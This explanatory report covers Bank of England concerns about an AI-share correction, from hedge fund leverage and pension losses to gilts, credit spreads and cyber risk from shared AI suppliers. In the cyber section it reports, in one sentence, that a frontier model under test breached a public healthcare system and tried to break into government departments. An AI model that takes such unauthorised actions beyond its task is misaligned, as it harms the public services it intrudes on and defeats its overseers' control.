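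Withdrawals can also force a fund to sell, and they are most dangerous when its assets are hard to sell. Suppose a private credit fund has $10 in cash and $90 of loans, which it could sell quickly only at 80 cents on the dollar. If investors who own half the fund withdraw their $50, the fund pays out its cash and sells $50 of loans to raise the other $40. The remaining investors, whose half was also valued at $50, are left with $40 of loans. Investors who expect others to withdraw therefore have a good reason to withdraw first.

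Funds can prevent this by limiting withdrawals, and the Bank of England noted in March that some private credit funds for individual investors had done so. But an investor who needs cash and cannot get it from one fund may sell something else, such as shares in a large technology company. In November the ECB listed rising leverage and withdrawals among the pressures on investment funds.

Other investors do the opposite and buy after a fall. A pension fund that aims to keep 60 per cent of its money in shares and 40 per cent in bonds might start with $60 in shares and $40 in bonds. If shares drop by 10 per cent, it has $54 in shares out of a total of $94. To get back to 60 per cent, it buys $2.40 of shares and pays for them by selling bonds. Bargain hunters also buy, on a larger scale, if they think the price has fallen too far. The pension fund does less to slow the fall in shares when bonds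 fall too, because the proportions then hardly change and it has little reason to buy.

### Who has borrowed to buy shares

Hedge funds' balances with their prime brokers for trading in shares reached a record by July 2026. The Bank of England said information from supervisors suggested that these balances had grown by around 40 per cent worldwide in a year. Market contacts also told the Bank that funds had recently concentrated their holdings in particular sectors, such as semiconductors. So borrowing had grown rapidly while many of the borrowers were buying the same kind of share.

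The funds get leverage from banks through loans secured on shares, as in the example above, and through derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. For example, a bank might agree to pay the fund any gain on $100 of shares. In return, the fund covers any loss, pays a fee and puts down a deposit. This gives the fund almost the same exposure as borrowing to buy the shares. British banks were providing more of both by the summer. The Bank's figures may understate the derivatives, because only funds managed or based in the UK have to report them.

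Banks have a strong incentive to keep lending to hedge funds. The funds' demand for borrowing, some of it for bets on AI, helped lift the largest Wall Street banks' revenue from share trading to record highs, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund demand for leverage drives Wall Street equities revenue*.

The 40 per cent figure needs care, because balances can grow while the leverage ratio stays the same. If the shares of the fund with $100 of shares and $80 of debt rise by 5 per cent, its own money grows from $20 to $25. It can then hold $125 of shares at the same leverage, so it buys $20 more and its debt rises to $100. Its borrowing has grown by a quarter, but it is still five times leveraged. The loop that worsens a fall can also speed up a rise, and it may have helped chip shares to nearly double in the first half of the year. Even so, Bailey (2026) said in *Financial Stability Report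 Press Conference* that leverage in equity markets was the weakness that had grown most notably since December.

Many hedge funds are also less exposed to the market than their borrowing suggests, because they sell some shares short, meaning they sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A fund that owns $100 of some shares and has sold short $80 of others loses only about $1 when every share falls by 5 per cent. But this does not protect the fund if similar funds all close their positions at once. Their selling pushes down the prices of the shares they own, and their buying pushes up the prices of the ones they sold short, so they all lose on both. In August 2007 several funds that traded with similar computer models lost heavily within a few days, although the market as a whole moved little.

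The Bank tries to find out when funds would start to sell. Its staff ask managers how large a loss they would accept before cutting their borrowing, and use the answers in simulations of market stress. The staff look especially at funds that own both shares and government bonds, since a fund with losses on one may sell the other to raise cash.

### The swings of 2026

The year's falls in AI shares began well before Bailey's interview. The Nasdaq Composite's largest one-day fall between 5 June and the end of October came on 5 June, going by Times of Oman's *Wall Street tumbles as AI spending concerns trigger tech selloff* (2026). Another bad week followed in late June. September was hard for hedge funds, as bond yields and oil prices rose and AI shares swung, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds face September setback*. Yet the S&P 500 set a record in October.

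In the week to 16 October, the Nasdaq had its worst week since June. EconoTimes' *Wall Street Falls as AI Stocks Slide and Oil Prices Surge* (2026) attributed this to renewed doubts about AI investment, higher oil prices and uncertainty over US interest rates. On 22 October, the Nasdaq fell by 2.6 per cent and the S&P 500 by 1.2 per cent as AI shares pulled down markets around the world, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026).

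Company results set off the next fall. On 29 October Alphabet's shares lost more than 12 per cent, their worst day ever, after the company reported that it had burned through more cash in the summer than in the spring. Amazon's shares fell the next day, after it disclosed that it had spent $42.4 billion more over the past year than it took in. Associated Press' *The sell-off for tech stocks deepens* (2026) reported that Intel was down by about 31 per cent that afternoon because of a weak profit forecast, and that Nvidia was down by about 5 per cent. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager, said the market was moving from "hopes and dreams" to a "show me" phase.

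A week later, politics triggered a fall. Shares rallied on 4 November, the day after the US midterm elections, but lost more than they had gained the next day, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Pulling Back Sharply Following Yesterday's Rally* (2026). The Nasdaq fell by 5 per cent and the Dow by more than 1,800 points. Investors were asking what the Democrats' large gains would mean for AI regulation and data-centre construction, Compton reported in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (2026). Companies involved in that construction were at the centre of the selling, according to Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

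On 13 November the S&P 500 was still about 3 per cent below its record. It then lost 5.1 per cent in four trading days. By 19 November it had fallen six days in a row and was 8.2 per cent below its October peak, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). That erased about two-thirds of its gain in the year up to the peak. Investors welcomed Anthropic's stock market debut the same day, so they had not lost interest in every AI company. On 25 November shares fell steeply again in early trading but recovered most of the loss by the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

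The selling had become much broader by then. On 30 October nearly as many S&P 500 companies rose as fell, and investors bought US government bonds, so a saver with a mix of assets had some protection. On 19 November more than 90 per cent of them fell. Over those four days the Dow, which depends less on technology, lost 6.2 per cent, more than the Nasdaq's 5 per cent.

Forced selling could produce that pattern, because a fund that has to raise cash sells whatever it can, including shares unrelated to AI. Fear that an AI slump would hurt the whole economy could also produce it. Index figures don't show which explanation is right. The Bank has better evidence, since it talks to funds and their lenders. In November it concluded that vulnerabilities it had already identified had amplified some market moves. That finding covered financial markets in general, not just AI shares.

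The Bank of England linked hedge funds to one of these moves, the rise in French government bond yields. Market contacts suggested that hedge funds had contributed to it by reducing their leverage, on top of worries about France's politics and public finances. The effect on other markets, including gilts, was limited. Hedge funds pulled back more in Britain, where their net borrowing against gilts fell by around 40 per cent between early December and mid-April, but the gilt market also kept working.

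### What an 8 per cent fall can test

These episodes are good evidence that the system can cope with moderate falls. Within six weeks, investors sold in response to poor results, an election, expensive oil and high interest rates, and the selling did not set off a chain of failures. Because the shocks differed, markets are unlikely to have held up through a single stroke of luck.

The effects of a deeper fall are much harder to infer, because losses to borrowers and their lenders do not grow in proportion to the fall in prices. Bank staff have modelled a 45 per cent fall in US shares. The table shows how much of its own money a fund would have left if it held $100 of shares and did not sell.

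| Leverage | Own money at the start | After an 8.2% fall | After a 45% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $91.80 | $55 |
| Two times | $50 | $41.80 | $5 |
| Five times | $20 | $11.80 | Nothing, and the lender is $25 short |

After the smaller fall, every fund in the table can repay its lender in full. After the larger one, the fund with five times leverage owes $80 on shares worth $55. The fund with two times leverage can still repay its lender in full, but another fall of 10 per cent would leave it unable to.

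Real funds would sell long before they reached the last column. Their selling would protect their lenders but drive prices down for everyone else. The damage therefore depends on the speed of the fall as well as its size. The Bank's scenario spreads the 45 per cent fall over six quarters, which would give funds time to find buyers and reduce their debts gradually. A fall of 20 per cent in a week could do more damage to brokers, even though shareholders would lose less.

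Prices could also fall further, because the Bank still thought they were high on some measures after these losses, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) from the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞. The quick recoveries may have encouraged some investors to borrow again, because anyone who bought after the falls in June had made money by October.

### Why the dotcom crash did less damage than 2008

The S&P 500 lost about half its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and the Nasdaq Composite fell much further. Owners of Nasdaq shares lost around $5 trillion. The US recession of 2001 was mild and lasted eight months, and fewer than 20 US banks failed from 2000 to 2002.

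The 2008 crisis started with a smaller amount, the roughly $1.3 trillion that Americans with poor credit records owed on subprime mortgages in 2007. Much of that money was never lost, but the crisis still brought down Lehman Brothers, led governments to rescue some of the world's largest banks and caused the deepest recession since the 1930s. More than 300 US banks failed between 2008 and 2010.

Debt explains much of the difference. Most people who owned dotcom shares had bought them with their own money, directly or through pension and investment funds. At the peak in March 2000, customers of New York Stock Exchange brokers owed just under $280 billion on loans secured on shares, a small fraction of the market's value. A saver whose $100 of shares fell to $20 lost $80, but owed nothing and could keep the shares. Lenders lost billions on telecoms companies, but no large American bank failed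 as a result.

In 2008 the losses fell on banks that had very little money of their own at stake. Lehman's assets at the end of its 2007 financial year were about 31 times its own funds, so a fall of little more than 3 per cent in their value would wipe out those funds. It also borrowed much of its money for very short periods, often overnight, and its lenders could refuse to renew. Banks had packaged mortgages into complicated securities, and nobody could be sure which banks had large losses, so lenders were reluctant to lend to sound banks as well as weak ones.

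Withdrawals then spread the panic to investors who had thought their money was safe. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that many Americans treated like a bank account, had put a little over 1 per cent of its assets into Lehman's debt. When Lehman failed, that loss pushed the value of each share in the fund below the $1 investors expected to get back. Within days, investors took hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds, and companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans struggled to borrow.

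As in the dotcom boom, most shareholders have no debt to repay. The Bank of England judged in July that a fall in share prices on its own would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. Banks also have much more capital than in 2007. But AI companies and the investors who buy their shares now rely more on borrowing, and the investors' debt would cause trouble faster. A hedge fund's broker can ask for more money the morning after prices fall, while someone who owns a ten-year bond from a hyperscaler can sell it to another investor but cannot demand early repayment from the company.

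## How a fall would reach the UK

Most of the companies behind the AI boom are American, and so are most of their shareholders. A fall in the companies' value could still cost people in Britain money through their pensions, employers' borrowing costs and taxes.

In *All chips in!*, published on 24 October 2025, Bank of England staff first set out how such a fall might threaten financial stability. Until that year the boom had mostly involved shares, so they thought a fall would not necessarily do severe damage. They thought severe damage might come through hidden leverage, commodity markets, weaker American growth, or banks' loans to AI companies or to the funds that finance them. They expected the danger from loans to grow, but did not estimate Britain's exposure to any of these.

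The loans have grown faster than the staff's sources predicted. *All chips in!* cited a Morgan Stanley projection of $2.9 trillion of AI infrastructure spending worldwide from 2025 to 2028, including $800 billion from private credit. By May 2026 Morgan Stanley expected five companies alone to invest $1.9 trillion in two of those years. By July the Bank of England had also added a route through government bonds, which the paper did not cover.

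### Pensions and savings

UK share indices contain few AI companies, and the Bank of England considered them much less exposed than American ones. British savers are more exposed than British indices, because many own funds that track shares worldwide. AI companies make up about a quarter of the value of the world's listed shares, and so about a quarter of such a fund.

A worker with a £50,000 pension pot might hold £40,000 in a worldwide share fund and the rest in safer assets that keep their value. The worker's loss would depend on how far the fall spreads.

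| Shares that fall by 45 per cent | Loss | Proportion of the pot |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies only | £4,500 | 9 per cent |
| The whole S&P 500 | £9,000 | 18 per cent |
| All shares worldwide | £18,000 | 36 per cent |

A fall in the dollar could add to the loss. If American shares fall by 45 per cent and the dollar falls by 10 per cent against the pound, a British owner loses just over 50 per cent. In 2008 the dollar rose against the pound, which reduced the losses of British owners of American shares. Bank staff assumed a lasting fall in the dollar when they modelled an AI correction.

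A 30-year-old can wait decades for prices to recover, but someone about to retire may have to sell. Many pension providers therefore move older savers from shares into bonds, which protects them only if bonds hold their value. Workers whose employers promised them a pension based on salary are safer, because the employer has to make up any shortfall. Most private-sector schemes of this kind also hold far more bonds than shares.

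Government policy may increase households' exposure. The BBC reported that the 2025 Budget encouraged people to invest in shares by cutting the amount they can save in cash Isas (tax-free savings accounts).

It is not known how much British households have invested in AI shares. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dotcom one would cost investors outside the United States over $15 trillion, about a fifth of those countries' annual output. If British investors lost the same proportion of their country's output, they would lose about £600 billion. If they then cut their spending by 3p for each £1 lost, demand would fall by £18 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of GDP. Britain's actual share of the loss could be larger or smaller, and share prices have risen since Gopinath's estimate.

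### Banks and insurers

A British bank can be exposed to the same data centre several times over. It may lend to the developer, to a private credit fund that also lends to the developer, to a hedge fund that owns shares in the chip supplier, and to the power company that expects to sell it electricity. The bank might record these as loans to four different industries.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made investors wonder whether AI would need as much computing as they had thought. Shares in chipmakers, electricity companies and uranium producers fell together. *All chips in!*, a paper by Bank of England staff, called this a natural event study because a single piece of news revealed which companies depended on demand for computing. In July 2026 the Bank told financial firms to look for new links of this kind, for example between technology and utilities.

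*All chips in!* gives no figure for British banks' lending to AI, and neither does the July report's chapter on the subject. Bank staff warned that lenders might not know the full extent of their own exposure, so any total the banks reported could be too low.

Deals that pass risk from banks to other investors can also send it back to the banks. Suppose a bank pays a fund to cover the first £10 million of losses on its data-centre loans, and the fund borrows £6 million of that from a second bank. If the loans go bad, the first bank is protected, but the second may not get its money back. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, closely examines the more complex deals.

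Insurers that pay pensions for life prefer long bonds, such as the 100-year sterling bond that Alphabet sold, because the interest arrives over the same decades as the payments they have promised. An insurer that plans to keep such a bond can ignore a temporary fall in its price, but not a default. It may also have to hold more capital if rating agencies downgrade the borrower. The size of British insurers' AI holdings is as unclear as that of the banks.

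### Dearer loans for other companies

A British company that has never bought or sold anything related to AI could still pay more to borrow after a correction. Investors who have lost money on AI debt may demand higher returns from every borrower, and a fund whose investors are withdrawing money may stop lending.

Economists measure this through credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay to borrow compared with a government. In the Bank staff's scenario, these spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points. A company that has to replace a £100 million loan might then pay 9.5 per cent interest instead of 6, or £9.5 million a year instead of £6 million. If it earns £12 million a year before interest, its profit falls from £6 million to £2.5 million, and it will probably put off building a new factory.

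The Bank of England considers UK credit markets, especially those for high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies, highly exposed to the mood of investors abroad. Small companies and those that rely on private credit are also vulnerable. Higher borrowing costs would affect other companies later, because a company that fixed its interest rate for five years pays nothing extra until it has to borrow again.

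By the summer, AI borrowing had not made loans scarcer for other borrowers. Companies had sold about as many investment-grade bonds in sterling as in previous years, and credit spreads were low by historical standards. Low spreads help borrowers now, but they could rise a long way if investors become alarmed.

### Exports, investment and copper

The United States buys about a fifth of British exports, equal to roughly 6 per cent of UK GDP. If Americans cut those purchases by a tenth, Britain would lose about 0.6 per cent of GDP before any knock-on effects. Much of what they buy is financial and business services, and demand for these would probably fall in a market slump. A weaker dollar would also make British services more expensive for them.

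US growth depends partly on AI investment, which Bank staff noted in *All chips in!* had contributed unusually heavily in the first half of 2025. A correction could reduce that investment and make American shareholders spend less. The dotcom crash contributed to a mild US recession, mainly because businesses invested less.

The UK has its own AI investment boom, which a fall could end. Bailey singled out business services as an area where AI investment was supporting activity, according to EconoTimes. The Bank estimates that new AI activity is adding about 0.4 percentage points to this year's growth, and that contribution would turn negative if the activity shrank.

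The UK also has more data centres planned than any other European country, and investors have told the Bank they are ready to pay for them. Britain would mostly lose future growth if these projects were cancelled, since many of the data centres do not exist yet.

A fall could reach London through commodity prices. A one-gigawatt AI data-centre campus needs an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes of copper. If builders cancelled many such projects, the price of copper could fall sharply, which would hurt the large mining companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the biggest companies on the London stock market. Traders who had borrowed to bet on a rise would face margin calls.

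Something similar happened with nickel in March 2022, although the price was rising rather than falling. It more than doubled within hours. Traders who had bet on a fall struggled to meet their margin calls, and the London Metal Exchange suspended trading. The copper market is much larger, so it would probably take a larger shock to cause the same trouble.

### Why gilts depend on AI too

The FPC linked government bonds to AI in September because forecasts for public finances and growth partly assume that AI will make workers much more productive, ServerNews reported.

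Investors compare a government's debt with GDP because taxes come out of what the economy produces. Suppose that debt and yearly GDP are both £3 trillion, which is close to Britain's position. If the debt stays the same and GDP grows by 3.5 per cent (including inflation), the debt falls from 100 to 96.6 per cent of GDP. If GDP grows by only 3 per cent, it falls to 97.1 per cent, which is about half a point higher. This effect repeats every year that growth stays lower. A ratio that would otherwise have stayed at 100 per cent reaches about 105 per cent after ten years of slower growth.

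The government also collects less tax. After ten years GDP is almost 5 per cent smaller than it would have been. If the government's income is 40 per cent of GDP, it loses nearly 2 per cent of GDP a year, and has to borrow that amount, raise taxes or cut spending.

A lower growth forecast can affect the government's budget long before growth itself falls short. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the government's budgets, lowered its forecast of yearly productivity growth from 1.3 to 1 per cent, which reduced the tax revenue it expected in 2029–30 by £16 billion.

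Lower interest rates could offset some of the damage. Apart from new borrowing for spending, the debt ratio depends on the gap between the interest rate on the debt and the growth rate of GDP. If both rates fall by half a point, the ratio ends up roughly where it would have been. Interest rates could fall along with growth after an AI slump, because companies would need less capital for data centres and worried investors might move money from shares into government bonds.

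But slower growth affects the whole debt immediately, while a lower interest rate affects only new bonds. If the government replaces a tenth of its debt each year, a half-point fall in yields saves it 0.05 per cent of GDP in the first year.

The worst outcome would be for investors to doubt that the government could control its debt, so that yields rose as growth fell. With debt equal to a year's GDP, one extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 1 per cent of GDP a year. Britain has some protection because its bonds run for longer on average than those of most rich countries, although it has recently sold more short-dated ones. But the Bank of England cites an IMF estimate that investors who respond quickly to prices, such as investment funds and foreigners, own at least half of British government debt.

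The Bank expects this kind of disappointment to do the most harm in countries whose growth prospects depend heavily on AI, a description that fits the United States better than Britain. The Bank's own central forecast leaves out most of the productivity gain that British managers expect from AI, so a disappointment would lower it little. The Financial Express' *What AI windfall?* (2026), a Reuters analysis, reports that American policymakers are already optimistic about growth from AI. The economists it quotes think that even a productivity boom would only give heavily indebted governments more time to put their finances in order.

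Trouble in the US could still spread to Britain because some investors hold both countries' bonds. Hedge funds with losses on AI shares could also push down gilt prices by selling gilts to repay their loans, even if investors had no doubts about the public finances. In November, the Bank warned of such sales of government bonds, Morningstar reported.

Hedge funds' leveraged gilt positions reached a record of nearly £100 billion in November 2025, according to the news site One Stop ESG. Their net borrowing against gilts then fell sharply until April. It also declined somewhat between July and November, but the Bank of England still considered their leverage high by historical standards. These funds own only a small part of the gilt market, but many follow similar strategies, so their sales could move prices a great deal.

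### What the scenarios estimate

The Bank staff's July scenario estimates the combined effect of several of these routes. In it, investors lower their estimates of AI's productivity and profits, US shares fall by 45 per cent, credit spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points, the dollar weakens, and UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. In a £3 trillion economy, that is £66 billion a year, about as much as the Bank expects the economy to grow in 2026.

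Higher credit spreads account for about half of the damage (1.1 points), falling share prices for about 36 per cent (0.8 points), and everything else for the remaining 0.3 points. Adding up the AI shares that British people own would therefore miss most of the risk.

A loss of 2.2 per cent would be painful but much smaller than the fall of about 6 per cent in 2008 and 2009. It is also less than half the 5 per cent fall in the Bank's 2025 test, which the largest British banks passed.

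The result depends on investors being able to trade gilts and US government bonds without difficulty, even though debt rises as a proportion of GDP in the scenario. The Bank of England acknowledged that the consequences for financial stability could have been greater if those markets had come under pressure. So 2.2 points is a reasonable estimate for a severe fall in shares and corporate bonds, but too low for one that also disrupts gilts.

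In its January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update*, the IMF estimated that a moderate correction in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. This result is not directly comparable with the previous one, because the IMF assumed a much smaller fall in share prices and its figure covers the whole world.

### Several shocks at once

If three shocks were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given year, all three would happen in the same year only once in a thousand years on average. The Bank is worried because the shocks it is watching are connected, which makes them more likely to happen together.

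War in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies from late February 2026, when the Strait of Hormuz closed to shipping. Oil cost around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of $68 over the previous decade. The price fell after the United States and Iran signed an agreement in June, but the conflict resumed, and Financial News listed oil at about $103 on 3 November.

Expensive energy pushes up inflation, and central banks respond by raising interest rates. The Monetary Policy Committee increased Bank Rate from 3.75 to 4 per cent in November (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026). Higher rates make AI companies' distant profits worth less today and their new borrowing more expensive. They also increase governments' interest payments. A single event abroad can therefore weaken AI shares, corporate borrowers and public finances at the same time.

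These connections also make the usual remedies harder to use. During the dotcom crash the FTSE 100 lost about half its value, but the British economy kept growing. The Bank cut its rate from 6 per cent in early 2000 to 3.5 per cent by mid-2003, which made mortgages and business loans cheaper. If AI shares crashed while oil was pushing up prices, the Bank would find it harder to cut, because cheaper borrowing might add to inflation. A government already heavily in debt would also have less room to support households and businesses.

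Savers would also lose some of their protection if gilts fell alongside shares. Someone with £60 in shares and £40 in gilts would lose £8 if shares fell by 20 per cent and gilts gained 10 per cent. If gilts fell by 10 per cent instead, the loss would be £16.

An AI slump might ease one of the other problems, because lower demand for electricity, chips and capital would take some pressure off inflation and interest rates. But that relief could take months to arrive, which is too long for a fund facing a margin call.

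### Why the Bank still calls Britain resilient

British banks have large profits to absorb losses. Their underlying return on tangible equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' money excluding assets such as goodwill, rose to 17.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, Financial News reports. Few of their borrowers were in trouble. The banks kept lending after the energy shock, and the Bank of England saw no sign that they were holding back loans to protect their capital.

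Gilt yields have risen a long way this year, but the gap between buying and selling prices stayed within its normal range, so investors could still trade at reasonable cost. The Bank of England found that yields had risen mainly because investors expected higher interest rates, partly as a result of surprisingly strong growth. Worries about politics and public finances played a larger part in France. For now, the rise in gilt yields is not good evidence that investors have lost confidence in the British government.

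The IMF has also credited prudent British policies with keeping the economy resilient through repeated shocks. But it said the war had weakened near-term prospects and slow productivity growth continued to hold the country back.

Household and company debt is below its historical average relative to incomes or the size of the economy. In July the Bank of England judged that only a severe shock would bring their repayment burden close to its earlier peaks. But these are national totals, and the people and companies with the most debt are often not the ones with the most savings. By November the Bank thought some households and businesses would struggle to withstand further shocks.

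About 6.5 million households face higher mortgage payments over the next three years, according to *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026) from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Raising the rate on a £200,000 mortgage with 25 years left from 4 to 5 per cent adds about £113 to the monthly payment. Most borrowers can probably manage that while they keep their jobs. If a correction also led employers to cut staff, some borrowers would fall behind on their payments.

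## Cyberattacks and shared AI suppliers as a second source of shocks

A financial shock can also begin with a computer failure, even when AI shares are rising. In the same BBC interview, Bailey said AI had created a "much more powerful way of uncovering vulnerabilities" in software. Dina reports that he added it could be a very powerful weapon in the wrong hands. Vulnerabilities are flaws that an intruder could use to steal data or stop a program from working.

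### From an outage to a market shock

Suppose a company expects £10 million from a customer this afternoon and owes its suppliers £9 million this evening. If an attack stops the customer's bank from sending payments, the company cannot pay its suppliers, although neither it nor its customer is short of money. Most suppliers can wait a day, but a broker that has made a margin call on a hedge fund may not. If the fund's payment does not arrive, the broker cannot be sure whether the fund's bank has a technical fault or the fund has run out of money. The broker may sell the fund's shares to protect itself, so a computer fault at one bank can cause a forced sale.

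Something close to this happened in November 2023, when a cyberattack disabled systems at the American brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage settled trades in US government bonds for other investors. With its systems down, it temporarily owed the bank BNY Mellon $9 billion, far more than its capital. ICBC put money into the brokerage, and the bond market kept working. If the attack had hit several large brokers at once, fewer firms would have been left to take over their business.

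Fear can spread the damage further. Customers who cannot see their balances may move their money as soon as the system comes back, and traders who doubt the prices on their screens may stop trading. Sound companies may default if a bank takes a week to restore payments, whereas an outage fixed by the evening is only a nuisance.

### Many firms, few suppliers

An outage is much more dangerous when it hits many firms together. Suppose ten banks use ten different suppliers, and each supplier fails on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, five or more banks will be out of action together on about one day in 40 million. Then suppose all ten banks switch to the same, more reliable supplier, which fails on only one day in 1,000. Each bank has a tenth as many outages, so the switch is sensible for each of them, but all ten now stop together about once every three years.

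The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, surveyed firms about such dependence for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Banks, insurers, investment firms and others sent 196 responses, but only 105 firms completed the full survey, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The table compares the results with those of the two previous surveys.

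| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Most important AI systems from outside suppliers | – | 35% | 53% |
| Cloud relationships with the three largest providers | – | 73% | 79% |

The trend is approximate because different firms answered each time and the questions changed. For instance, the last figure for 2026 covers other computing services as well as cloud. The 2024 figure comes from *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

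The growing use of outside suppliers for important systems matters most. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the share of AI systems firms rated as highly important fell from 16 per cent in 2024 to about 7 per cent, but the number of such systems rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled. Ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of that total, so these percentages largely describe a few heavy users.

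Only 24 per cent of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from outside suppliers, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves. Some 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and on contracts, which may entitle a bank to compensation but cannot restart its payments.

The 79 per cent figure is a rough measure of danger. A bank that pays for a backup cloud provider becomes safer but adds another relationship to the count. On the other hand, a bank may buy software from three companies without knowing that all three run on the same cloud and use the same AI model.

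Suppliers can fail without an attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. An error that leaves the computers running could be harder to notice. A supplier's bad update might make several firms' trading systems miscalculate risk at the same time, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report.

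### Attackers, defenders and open-weight models

An AI model that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner as well as intruders. Who benefits more depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the owner can install a repair. If AI cuts the time needed to find a flaw from three months to a day, but a bank still needs 30 days to test and install the repair, an attacker gains more than the bank does. The bank can work faster, but Bailey told MPs that faster repairs can cause operational problems of their own (Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). For example, the CrowdStrike update that crashed computers in 2024 was meant to protect them from attack.

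Defenders also need access to the best models. In April Bailey said that Anthropic, with its new Mythos model, might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* reported that six weeks after the model first caused concern, British banks still could not use it to check their own systems. In July the Bank of England set up a forum where financial firms with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. One of the forum's articles, the Bank's *Frontier AI*, explains how to use such models for cyber defence in a controlled way.

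In November the Bank of England singled out AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, and open-weight models as areas where capabilities had grown notably since July. It said these developments were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. The developer of a proprietary model can close an attacker's account, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

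The Bank also said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, whether they work alone or interact with others. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused testing of its frontier model in September after finding that the model had breached Australia's public healthcare system and tried to break into several US federal departments. Developers can therefore cause such incidents by accident, even if they keep their models away from criminals.

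Financial firms take the threat seriously. In the joint survey, 57 per cent of respondents rated the current risk of large-scale exploitation of AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, and 80 per cent expected it to be high or severe within one to three years. These figures reflect the opinions of people who have to defend the systems, rather than counts of attacks.

### When agents move money

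Agents could also cause trouble without any attack or malfunction. Suppose a million savers each keep £10,000 at a bank, and a rival offers a better interest rate. If 1 per cent of them switch on the first day, the bank loses £100 million of deposits. If half of them have agents that look for the best rate every hour, the bank could have to find £5 billion in cash within a few hours.

The FPC warned in November that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Agents that respond to the same information could also amplify market swings. Project Logos, which the Bank runs with an arm of the Bank for International Settlements, studies this by letting AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

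This danger is mostly in the future. Of the firms that completed the survey, 80 per cent had agents supporting human decisions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year to carry out trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Customers' own agents may spread sooner, and some financial firms already restrict outside agents' access to accounts. The FPC said it was still unclear who would compensate a customer whose agent made a bad transaction.

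### Bailey's essay of 30 September

The day before the BBC interview was published, Bailey set out in an essay how he thought society should deal with frontier AI. The essay starts from the idea that the most advanced models are improving themselves. Ingham reports that Bailey compared this, without an effective way for people to step in, to a "closed loop" in which the model "progressively governs itself". The ability to intervene matters more as systems become more capable. Bailey wrote that society should "unequivocally" keep the ability to set limits on these systems and revise them as the technology develops.

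He wanted to begin with rigorous testing before and after a model's release, and wrote that regulation is "not, in my view, the right place to start". Over time, regulators could turn the test results into standards for the financial system.

This order matters because regulators could require every payment agent to stop within a second of being told to, but without tests they would not know whether agents can do this reliably, whether one second is fast enough, or how to catch an agent that passes the test and then fails at work. Models also need testing after release because one that was harmless in a laboratory may cause damage once a bank connects it to customers' accounts.

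But testing a model does not give the Bank the power to intervene. If testers found an American model dangerous, the Bank could press British banks not to use it, but it could not stop the developer from releasing it. Attackers could then use the model even against banks that avoided it. Bailey's right to intervene would eventually require a law or an international agreement.

Testing also depends on access to the models. City AM, the newspaper that published Lyon's article, has reported that the White House told AI companies to withhold models from the UK's safety watchdog. Bailey had already called for international coordination on testing models before their wider release in his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026). If American developers or their government refuse access, Britain will have to rely on tests it did not design or wait until the models are on sale.

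### Binding rules now, or guidance first

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, chaired by Meg Hillier, has pressed for faster action. In January 2026 it accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. In April it criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the critical third parties regime before the end of the year. Under this regime, regulators directly oversee companies whose services the financial system depends on. Hillier said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

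The Treasury has since done part of what the committee wanted by designating the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Oversight was due to start on 13 July. Nikhil Rathi, head of the FCA, warned that one failure at a provider shared by thousands of firms could "reverberate across the financial system", Wraight reports.

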